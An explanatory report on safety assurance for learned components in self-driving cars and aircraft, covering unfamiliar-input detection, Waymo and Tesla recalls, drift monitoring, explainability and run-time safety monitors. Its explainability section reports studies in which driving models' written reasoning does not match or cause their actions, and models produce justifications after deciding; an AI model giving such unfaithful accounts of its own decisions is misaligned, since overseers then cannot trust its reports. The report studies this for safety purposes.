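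Here f(x) is the feature list for the new input, μ is the average feature list for a category, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose there are two features, which vary independently. For traffic cones, they average 4 and 2, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A new object classified as a cone has features of 6 and 3.5. It is two standard deviations from the average on the first feature and three on the second, so its distance is √(4 + 9), or about 3.6.

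The developer still has to decide whether 3.6 is too far. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using examples held back from training. Suppose the developer measures the distance for 999 held-back images of cones and finds that 4 of them lie at least 3.6 away. The new object then gets the value

p = (1 + 4) / (1 + 999) = 0.005

If the system flags everything with p at or below 0.01, it will flag at most 1% of ordinary cones on average. This mathematical guarantee holds for any network, as long as the new cones come from the same distribution as the held-back ones. But a camera that processes ten images a second could still produce a false alarm every ten seconds, so developers choose a much lower threshold or wait for the warning to persist over several images. The guarantee also does not limit how many unfamiliar objects the system will fail to flag.

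### How often the detectors fail

Researchers usually score a detector by the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and a coin toss scores 50%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compares detection methods on a network trained to recognise a thousand categories of object, among other tests. ASH, one of the strongest methods, scored about 96% on images that differed obviously from the training data, such as close-ups of textures, but about 78% on new categories that resembled the old ones. Simply using the network's confidence in its answer scored about 85% and 76% on the same two tests, so years of research had improved detection by about 11 points for obvious cases but only about two for lookalikes.

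A network's confidence also becomes less reliable as conditions get worse. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) applied increasing amounts of blur, noise and other damage to test images and found that the gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy grew. Ensembles performed best, but they also got worse.

None of these methods can detect pure concept shift. If only the meaning of the images has changed, familiar and unfamiliar cases look alike, so any detector that uses only the image will score exactly 50%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more broadly that common methods measure whether the features are unusual or whether the network is unsure of its label, neither of which establishes whether the input belongs to the situations the network was trained for.

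### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Poor visibility is easy to foresee, but a system still has to detect when visibility is too poor for it to work safely. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas with the company's Full Self-Driving software. Four of them had crashed in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and one of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Despite its name, the software is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly.

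NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026 and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency was concerned that the software had failed to detect its cameras' degraded view, or had warned the driver only just before the crash. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA can press for a recall, a formal safety correction filed with the regulator. It does not mean that the agency has found the cars defective.

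Tesla's software relies on cameras alone, so its safety in these conditions depends heavily on detecting the degraded view early enough for a person to react.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until the lights go off and the bus folds in its stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus. NHTSA wrote to the company that the car came out of a side street, passed close to students getting off, and turned left across the front of the bus.

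NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the cause. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

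The shift came from inside the software, where an old rule began to receive a new kind of prediction. The buses, lights and stop arms on the street were the same as before, so an out-of-distribution detector checking the camera images would have found nothing unusual.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over keeping out of the way. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. But after the update, the school district in Austin reported another violation on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*.

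At least one later violation had a different cause, a mistake by a remote human agent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo that met a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car correctly stopped, before any other vehicle did, and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

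In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether Waymo's earlier fix for school bus violations was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The problem therefore continued, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if the rate had dropped sharply. Comparing the rates would require the number of incidents and school bus encounters in each period. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says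 it has received no citations since March.

### Retesting after an update

A change to one part of a driving system can disrupt another part that nobody touched, so developers retest the whole system before each release. They replay recorded drives through the old and new software and look at every moment when the two behave differently. If the new software brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind won't react, so developers also use simulated road users that do.

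Even a careful test can miss rare failures. Suppose an update makes a car drive off too early at one in every 500 stopped school buses. A test with 100 such encounters has an 82% chance of showing no failures (0.998¹⁰⁰). The developer needs about 1,500 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Road tests before the August release would also have taken place mostly during the school holidays, when few school buses run.

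For these reasons, developers release updates to part of the fleet first and watch for changes. Waymo rolled out its school-bus fix in stages. It had identified the original fault through field monitoring. The first known event was on 22 September, days after the August release reached most of the fleet, but Waymo did not decide to issue the fix until 30 October.

### Flooded roads and freeway construction

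On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. The error was in the car's response, not its perception. Waymo's interim fix narrowed the ODD without changing the driving software, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This kind of restriction depends on accurate forecasts. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

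Freeway construction zones caused more persistent trouble. They consist of familiar objects, such as cones, signs and lorries, in arrangements that change from night to night. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of two groups of incidents:

- In Phoenix in April, six cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures.
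- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but cars in a fleet run the same software, so a layout that misleads one is likely to mislead the others.

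Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them higher among competing hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

### Closed lanes, hand signals and the freeway ban

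Closed-lane incidents continued after Waymo's June fix. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, but the update did not prevent three more incidents on 9 November, which Rivers also reports.

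California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited three that had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates those entries to 5 November, before the update. They may be among the eight earlier incidents, or may be the three that the recall documents place on 9 November.

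The DMV also cited an incident on Highway 280, where a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that officers in a traffic break weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding traffic back so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. Drivers who have never seen one usually work out that they should stay behind. The police car and its lights would have been familiar to the software, but the officers were using their movement across the lanes, rather than a sign or lane marking, to tell drivers to stay back.

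Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country a week after the ban took effect, and on 19 November it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It had no software remedy for closed lanes by the end of the month, so its fix was to keep the vehicles off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. The California restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

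A second recall filed the same day concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would remember the instruction and wait. To do the same, the software has to keep following an instruction after losing sight of the officer, and recognise when the instruction no longer applies. Waymo completed an update on 6 November. A month is too short to tell whether it works, because few trips involve an officer directing traffic and even fewer involve the car losing sight of one at a crucial moment.

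### Moving to a new city

A new city can differ in several ways at once, such as in its road layouts, traffic laws, signs and driving habits. Operators usually map the streets, drive them with a person on board, retrain the software on recordings from those drives and then phase out the onboard person. Waymo, which operates in 15 American cities, also uses closed-course trials. Collecting this experience is slow and expensive.

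In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the recordings with simulation. They started with a driving policy (the software that chooses a car's movements) trained to imitate human drivers in Boston. They then built a simulator of Singapore from a lane-level map, the speed limits and rough traffic densities. Copies of the policy drove every car in the simulator and learned by trial and error. Each copy earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road.

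A policy trained only on those points might find strange but effective ways to drive, which real drivers would not expect. Wang and colleagues therefore penalised it for straying from its original habits:

objective = reward − λ × D(π⁰, π)

Here π⁰ is the Boston policy, π is the new one, and D measures how much their choices differ. A larger λ keeps the driving closer to the human style learned in Boston but leaves less room to adapt. Singapore drives on the left, so the new policy had to drop some of the old habits.

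The unadapted Boston policy reached its destination in 42% of the Singapore test scenes, and the adapted one did so in more than 90%. The adapted policy also drove more like real Singapore drivers, scoring about 0.765 on a standard measure of realism, compared with 0.679 for the unadapted policy.

The result suggests that a map contains much of the information a planner needs about a new city. But each scene lasted only nine seconds, so a 90% success rate still means a failure about every 90 seconds, though many failures would be missed destinations rather than crashes. The simulator also gave the policy the positions of nearby cars and lanes, so the experiment did not test whether a car could recognise Singapore's signs, vehicles or pedestrians. A developer would still need real images from the city for that.

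### Drift in aircraft

An aircraft's network stays frozen after approval, but its operating conditions keep changing. Airports repaint runways and replace lamps with LEDs, camera lenses age, and an operator may add airports with unfamiliar terrain. Engineers call gradual shifts like these "drift."

In guidance issued in 2024, EASA asks developers to plan which data an aircraft will record in service, and to set target values and thresholds that would show when the design assumptions no longer hold. Airlines have long analysed recorded flight data for signs of trouble, so the practice fits an existing routine.

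A camera-based landing aid shows how such monitoring could work. After each landing, the operator compares the runway position that the network estimated with the position from satellite navigation. Individual errors vary too much to reveal a small change, so the operator keeps a running total, known as a cumulative sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − μ − k)

Here eₜ is the error on the latest landing, μ is the average error measured before approval, and k is a small allowance for chance. Suppose μ is 1 metre, k is 0.25 metres, and the operator investigates when the total, S, exceeds 5. While errors average 1 metre, S keeps falling back towards zero. If new runway lights raise the average to 1.5 metres, S grows by about 0.25 per landing and reaches the limit after about 20 landings. With a lower limit, the operator would detect the change sooner but get more false alarms.

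This method works because the aircraft has an independent measurement to compare with. A driverless car has no equivalent record of which pedestrians were there, so its operator must rely on indirect signs such as hard braking or disagreement between sensors. Car developers can respond faster, though, because they can update the whole fleet within days. A changed network in an aircraft generally needs new approval, so the quickest response to drift is to restrict where the function may operate. Few certified aircraft use learned components yet, and there is almost no public record of how often drift occurs in flight.

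## Can the system's decisions be explained, and who needs the explanation?

After Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in 2025, the company traced the fault to a rule that had begun receiving a new kind of prediction. Engineers could find that cause because the software had separate parts to examine. An end-to-end network has no such parts, and nobody can read a reason from its weights. Researchers have developed several methods for explaining a network's output, but these can produce plausible explanations that are not faithful, meaning that they don't reflect what caused the action.

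### Four users and two kinds of explanation

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA identifies four groups who need explanations: those who develop a system, those who approve it, those who work with it in operation, and those who analyse its behaviour afterwards. These groups have different questions and different amounts of time to consider the answers.

| User | Typical question | Time available | Useful information |
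|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why did the car brake on a clear road? | Days or weeks | Which parts of the input changed the output |
| Approving authority | Does the system work as intended throughout its operating conditions? | Months | Test results, known weaknesses and signs of bias |
| Pilot or operator | Should I accept this advice? | Seconds | A short reason, a confidence level, a warning when conditions are outside the limits |
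| Accident investigator | What data did the system receive, and what did it do? | Months | A time-stamped record of inputs, outputs and human actions |

EASA says developers, authorities and investigators need details of the system's inner workings, which it calls development and post-operational explainability. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other users need operational explainability, which means information they can understand and use while they work.

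EASA asks for recordings that show investigators the sequence of inputs and outputs, and any breakdown in communication between the system and its user. An aircraft must keep these recordings in memory that can survive a crash. A recording does not explain why a network produced an output, but investigators can replay the recorded inputs through the same frozen network and change them one at a time.

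For pilots, the timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. If a system can lower the landing gear, EASA wants it to inform the crew first, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may only distract the crew, so the system can provide it afterwards. Pilots can also learn during training how the system usually works, which EASA calls latent explainability.

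The need for operational explanations depends on the level of automation. EASA splits each of its levels into A and B. A Level 1A system that highlights nearby traffic needs nothing beyond existing cockpit design rules, while a Level 1B system that recommends a diversion airport has to help the pilot judge the recommendation. Nobody operates a Level 3B system, so nobody needs an explanation during the flight, but developers, authorities and investigators still need explanations at other times. In a driverless taxi, the nearest equivalent to the pilot is the remote assistance worker, who may have seconds to decide whether a school bus has its signals on.

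### Four methods applied to one braking decision

Suppose a car approaches a junction at 30 mph. The light is green, a pedestrian is standing on the kerb and a van is parked on the right. The car plans to slow to 18 mph within two seconds, and an engineer wants to know why.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the visible objects in a similar scene by their influence on the car. The green light is an active cause because the car proceeds in response to it. The pedestrian is dormant and would matter only if they stepped into the road. The parked vehicle is a distractor, with no plausible influence on the car. The engineer has to find out whether the network's output depends on each object in the way these categories describe.

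**Heat maps.** A heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel according to its influence on the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

sᵢ = |∂b / ∂xᵢ|

Here b is the amount of braking and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. A large sᵢ means a slight change to that pixel would change the braking. In this case, the map is bright over both the pedestrian and the van. It shows where the network is sensitive but not what it has detected there, which could be the van's size, position or lights. A gradient map can also fail to highlight a decisive object, because when the evidence for a pedestrian is overwhelming, a slight change to any one pixel doesn't affect the braking.

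**Counterfactual inputs.** The engineer edits the image, runs the network again and compares the results:

effect of an object = planned speed without it − planned speed with it

| Image | Planned speed after two seconds |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 mph |
| Without the pedestrian | 18 mph |
| Without the van | 29 mph |
| Without the sun's reflection on the van's rear light | 28 mph |

The pedestrian had no effect on the speed. The van changed it by 11 mph, almost entirely because of a reflection that looked like an indicator signalling that the van was about to pull out.

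This is the most direct of the four methods, but it needs care. If the pedestrian and the van were each enough to cause braking, removing either one alone would change nothing, so the engineer should also remove both together. The edits can also leave traces of the removed object. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) chose editing software that also erased shadows and reflections, and discarded images that still showed traces such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights.

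**Intermediate outputs.** In a modular design, the engineer can check the log to see that the perception module detected both the pedestrian and the van, and that the prediction module gave the pedestrian a 3% chance of stepping out and the van a 65% chance of pulling out. The fault is therefore in the prediction module or the information it received. Investigators used this kind of log after a fatal Uber test-car crash in 2018 and found that the software had repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian. The engineer's log does not record why the prediction module gave the van a 65% chance, so the engineer still needs the edited images.

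**Written reasoning.** Some newer driving systems are vision-language-action models, which generate text about the scene as well as a path for the car. For this scene, the text might be "Slow down because a pedestrian is near the crossing." The edited images show that this explanation is false, even though it is easy to understand and describes sensible driving. A developer who relied on it would leave the fault in the car.

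### The 2018 checks on heat maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several kinds of heat map in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. The altered network could no longer recognise anything, so a heat map that reflected what the network had learned should have changed.

Plain gradient maps changed when the team randomised the network's upper layers, but maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed and still traced the outline of the object. A simple edge-finding program with no training produced similar pictures. In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn, and some methods still highlighted the object's shape.

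A crisp outline of a pedestrian in a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that the network recognised a pedestrian. Passing these checks shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but doesn't prove that it is faithful. EASA still lists saliency maps among the possible methods for image-based systems, but calls its list illustrative and expects it to change as research progresses.

### Does the written reasoning cause the action?

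In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, the text explaining a decision may not match the path the system produces. A language model takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and a prompt, then generates a short explanation called a "chain of causation". A second network produces the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), that network has access to the language model's internal data on the images and motion as well as the text. It can therefore produce a path without using the text.

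Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of a model with different information and scored how closely their three-second plans matched a human driver's:

| Information and training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, written reasoning | 92.6 |
| Images, motion and route data, no reasoning | 92.6 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.9 |
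| Images and written reasoning, no motion or route data | 54.6 |

Removing either the reasoning or the cameras made no difference. When the team replaced the decision in the model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, the score fell only to 92.4. In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, and in every case they inspected, the text still described the correct manoeuvre while the path went the other way.

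These scores partly reflect the benchmark. Over three seconds, a car's speed and recent path usually predict where it will go, so the average can stay high even if a model fails in the few scenes where it has to react to something new. A developer who trained on such data and watched only the average would have no reason to suspect that the model was not using its cameras.

Manalu and colleagues tested four existing models, without retraining them. They edited each model's text and measured how far the path moved, beyond the movement that a harmless rewording caused. For scale, they compared this with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. They also checked whether a path ended on the side, left or right, that the unedited text gave. Three of the models ran on the same set of scenes:

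| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of changing the decision in the text | Path ended on the side given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's text predicted the car's direction well, including on a second set of scenes, where the path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 cases. Yet changing the decision stated in the text moved the path much less than deleting the text. One likely reason is that the model also receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", which can shape both the text and the path, so the text can predict an action without causing it.

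Alpamayo-1.5 had the opposite pattern. Changing the decision in its text moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres, so the content of the text had some influence. But the direction given in its unedited text predicted where the path ended no better than chance. This measure may exaggerate the mismatch, because a car that moves left around a lorry and then returns to its lane ends up close to where it would have been anyway.

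Every test that puts false text into a model is also hard to interpret, because the images still show the real scene. A car that ignores the false text and follows its cameras is driving more safely, so a small effect shows that the text is a poor explanation, but not that the car is dangerous. Manalu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also editing the images and having the models generate new text. Encouragingly, the new text no longer mentioned the deleted object, but the new path did not always match the new text.

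Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about what caused a car's behaviour and what would change it. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting paths (r = −0.1), though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. In one scene, the researchers replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory versions, and its path did not change. The larger test by Manalu and colleagues found an average effect, so that scene is not typical.

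Written reasoning can strongly influence what some models do. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tested a navigation model that plans movements from images and instructions. Replacing the model's reasoning cut its navigation score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, from 72% to 12%. The average error in its detailed paths rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict a language model's decision from its internal activity before it had generated any reasoning. When altering that activity flipped the decision, the text the model generated often justified the new one. A driving model could also produce its reasons after it has made a decision.

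### Training for faithful reasoning

Rewarding good explanations can make them less faithful. When NVIDIA's researchers trained a model only to improve its reasoning, the reasoning's quality score rose from 3.1 to 4.5, according to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). But the model's driving paths became less accurate and matched the reasoning less often. The researchers therefore added rewards for accurate paths and for paths that matched the reasoning.

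*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes better training examples. A conventional, rule-based planner chooses a path, and software converts the planner's internal record into text, so the text is a true account of how the planner chose that path. A network trained on these examples could still produce the path without using the text, so it needs the same tests as any other model.

Even faithful reasoning can lead to bad driving. In *Counterfactual VLA* (2025), the model drafts a plan, generates a critique and revises the plan to match the critique. In one failure, the critique recommended an unnecessary lane change because the left lane "appears less congested", and the path drifted into that lane. This explanation is useful to a developer because the mistake is visible in the text.

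Long explanations also take time to generate, and a car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres every second. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes designs that move the reasoning into the network's internal numbers to save time. That leaves no text to check, so developers would need other tests to show what caused an action.

### Must a safety-critical system be inspectable?

EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system. The best argument for this view is that tests cover a limited number of situations, while knowing the cause of a fault helps engineers predict what will happen in situations they haven't tested. In the van example, a thousand test drives under cloud would never reveal the fault. An engineer who knows about the reflection can search the fleet's recordings for parked vehicles in low sun and check that a fix works in all of them.

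Others argue that a system should be judged by how it behaves within stated limits. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports a discussion among aviation engineers. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace said that his company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". Once frozen, a network always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test it repeatedly. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation added that the surrounding hardware and software must detect a failure, alert the pilot and switch to a safe mode. Collins began with a modest function, calculating the best cruising altitude.

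In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to a far more critical function. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sponsored their work but has not adopted it as policy. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's position and heading from three cameras' images, and the autopilot steers. The team treats the networks as black boxes. It lists the ways a wrong estimate could cause harm and sets requirements to prevent each one. It then uses an approach called "overarching properties" to build a safety argument from evidence about accuracy, robustness and training data.

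This approach is strong because it does not depend on any explanation being faithful. Authorities also judge human pilots mainly by what they do. But examiners have long experience of how people fail, while networks can fail in ways that few would expect. For example, reflective strips hid a pedestrian from two cars' braking systems. Repeatable outputs also offer limited reassurance, because a camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, and mathematical proofs can cover only some of the small variations between images.

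A behavioural argument also depends on reliably detecting when the system has left its stated limits, and current detectors often miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. Its supporters can reply that an independent safeguard need not identify the cause of an error, as long as it catches the dangerous result.

A plausible explanation can make people trust a wrong answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using reviews and law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The participants were not pilots, but a pilot with seconds to choose a diversion airport has even less chance to check the reasoning. EASA warns that users may trust a system too much or too little. In its 2024 guidance, it tells applicants to ensure that each explanation is valid, but does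 not say how.

A confidence level shown to a pilot is easier to validate than a written reason. Developers can take all the cases where the system gave 90% confidence and check whether it was right about 90% of the time. Written reasoning should not count as safety evidence until tests on the same version of the software show that the system's actions depend on that reasoning.

Modular designs are easier to inspect, but only if the planner depends on the outputs that engineers can see. A developer can add a list of detected objects to an end-to-end network, but the network may plan from other internal data instead. Engineers can test for this by deleting a van from the list and checking whether the car still brakes for it. They can also restrict the planner to the list, so that the list records everything the planner received. As in other modular designs, the planner then loses any information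 the list leaves out, and may drive less well.

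## How can the vehicle stay safe when its learned component is wrong?

Tests and explanations miss some of a network's errors, so designers surround the network with simpler parts that can stop an error from causing a crash. Engineers call this run-time assurance because it works while the vehicle is moving.

### A monitor, a switch and a backup

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to the late 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts, which work together as follows:

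1. The learned controller, which nobody has verified, proposes a command, such as holding the current speed.
2. A backup controller continuously computes a safe response of its own, such as full braking.
3. A monitor checks whether the learned controller's command would keep the vehicle inside a stated safe region.
4. If it would, a switch sends that command to the steering and brakes. If not, the switch sends the backup's command.
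5. Once the vehicle is well inside the safe region again, the learned controller gets control back.

Only the monitor, the switch and the backup need the strictest verification, and engineers can build all three from conventional software. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement without machine learning. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the 777's main controller is complex and highly optimised, while a secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

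The safe region has to exclude more than crashes. A car doing 34 mph five metres from a wall has not crashed, but no backup can save it. The region therefore contains only the states from which the backup can still recover, and the switching rule is:

use the learned command u only if Reach(x, u, Δt) ⊆ R

Here x is the vehicle's current state, Δt is the time before the backup could take effect, Reach is the set of all states the vehicle could be in by then, and R is the recoverable region.

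### The last chance to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second (34 mph) towards a stopped lorry, and the backup can brake at 6 m/s². Braking alone takes v²/2b, or 18.75 metres. A monitor that waits until the lorry is 18.75 metres away will act too late. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes need another 0.3 seconds to act, the car can travel 6 more metres before it slows, in which case it will hit the lorry at about 19 mph.

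The learned controller might also be accelerating during those 0.4 seconds. The full switching distance is:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b

where t is the delay, a is the greatest acceleration the learned controller could command, and b is the backup's braking.

| What the monitor allows for | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| Braking only | 18.8 m |
| A delay of 0.4 seconds as well | 24.8 m |
| Acceleration of 3 m/s² during the delay as well | 28.1 m |
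| A wet road that cuts braking to 4 m/s² as well | 39.0 m |

Following-distance rules extend this arithmetic to a moving car ahead.

A monitor that is always set for a wet road will brake about 11 metres too early on a dry one, often when the learned controller was about to stop smoothly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching depends on how well the designer can describe the recoverable region. A region calculated in advance needs little computing on board, but it has to be cautious enough for every condition. Computing the region during the drive allows for the actual road surface, but the calculation has to finish in time.

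The switch back to the learned controller needs its own margin, because if it happened at exactly 28.1 metres, the two controllers could alternate several times a second.

Verifying the backup in advance can also be difficult, especially for a group of aircraft that must avoid one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. Before the learned command goes through, the monitor confirms that a complete escape plan would still work afterwards, and stores the plan. If the next check fails, the vehicle follows the stored plan. Because the monitor checks each plan, the backup can be a neural network too. In simulated groups of F-16s, the method prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. The safety guarantee depends on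 an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

### When two channels fail together

A backup is a form of redundancy, which means having more than one channel that can do a job. Suppose each of two channels fails in one hour out of 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸).

Now suppose that fog causes 5% of each channel's failures and always defeats both channels at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If p is each channel's failure rate and β is the share of failures with a common cause, then:

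P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With β at 0.05, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is about 9 × 10⁻⁹. Both channels therefore fail together about once in 200,000 hours, 500 times the rate found by simply multiplying their failure rates. Adding a third channel with the same weakness in fog would leave that figure almost unchanged. For shared failures alone to occur no more than once in 100 million hours, they could make up at most 0.01% of each channel's failures.

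*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that such correlated faults are common in learned components and recommends channels with different algorithms or types of sensor. But channels developed separately can still fail together. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programs that students had written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

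### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. Before anyone trained a neural network, its designers used an optimisation method that weighs alerts against collisions to score five options in every situation: do nothing, or turn left or right, either gently or sharply. They stored the scores in a lookup table.

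The table was too big to store on board. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the raw calculation fills hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned out the table for horizontal turns by a factor of about 180, it would need at least 4 GiB of memory, but recent flight management computers from one major supplier have 512 MB.

Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the design. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height determine which network runs. That network receives the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and heading, and both speeds. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. Because the compression is approximate, a network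 might recommend the wrong turn in some encounters.

### What formal verification can prove

A test covers one input, while formal verification covers every input within a stated range. Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)
output = h₁ − h₂

An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. A verifier first bounds each neuron separately. Since h₁ can reach 1 and h₂ can be 0, this shows only that the output is at most 1. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. When h₂ is off, x is at most 0.5, and so is the output. When h₂ is on, the output is x − (x − 0.5), which is always 0.5. The output therefore never exceeds 0.5, which proves the property.

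An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, each of which can be on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verifiers avoid checking most of these individually by finding tight bounds that settle many at once.

In 2017, a program called Reluplex checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One property requires a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Some of the early checks took days, and others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools completed every check within 116 seconds. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 checks. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample, an input that breaks it, in the other 47.

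### From one decision to a whole encounter

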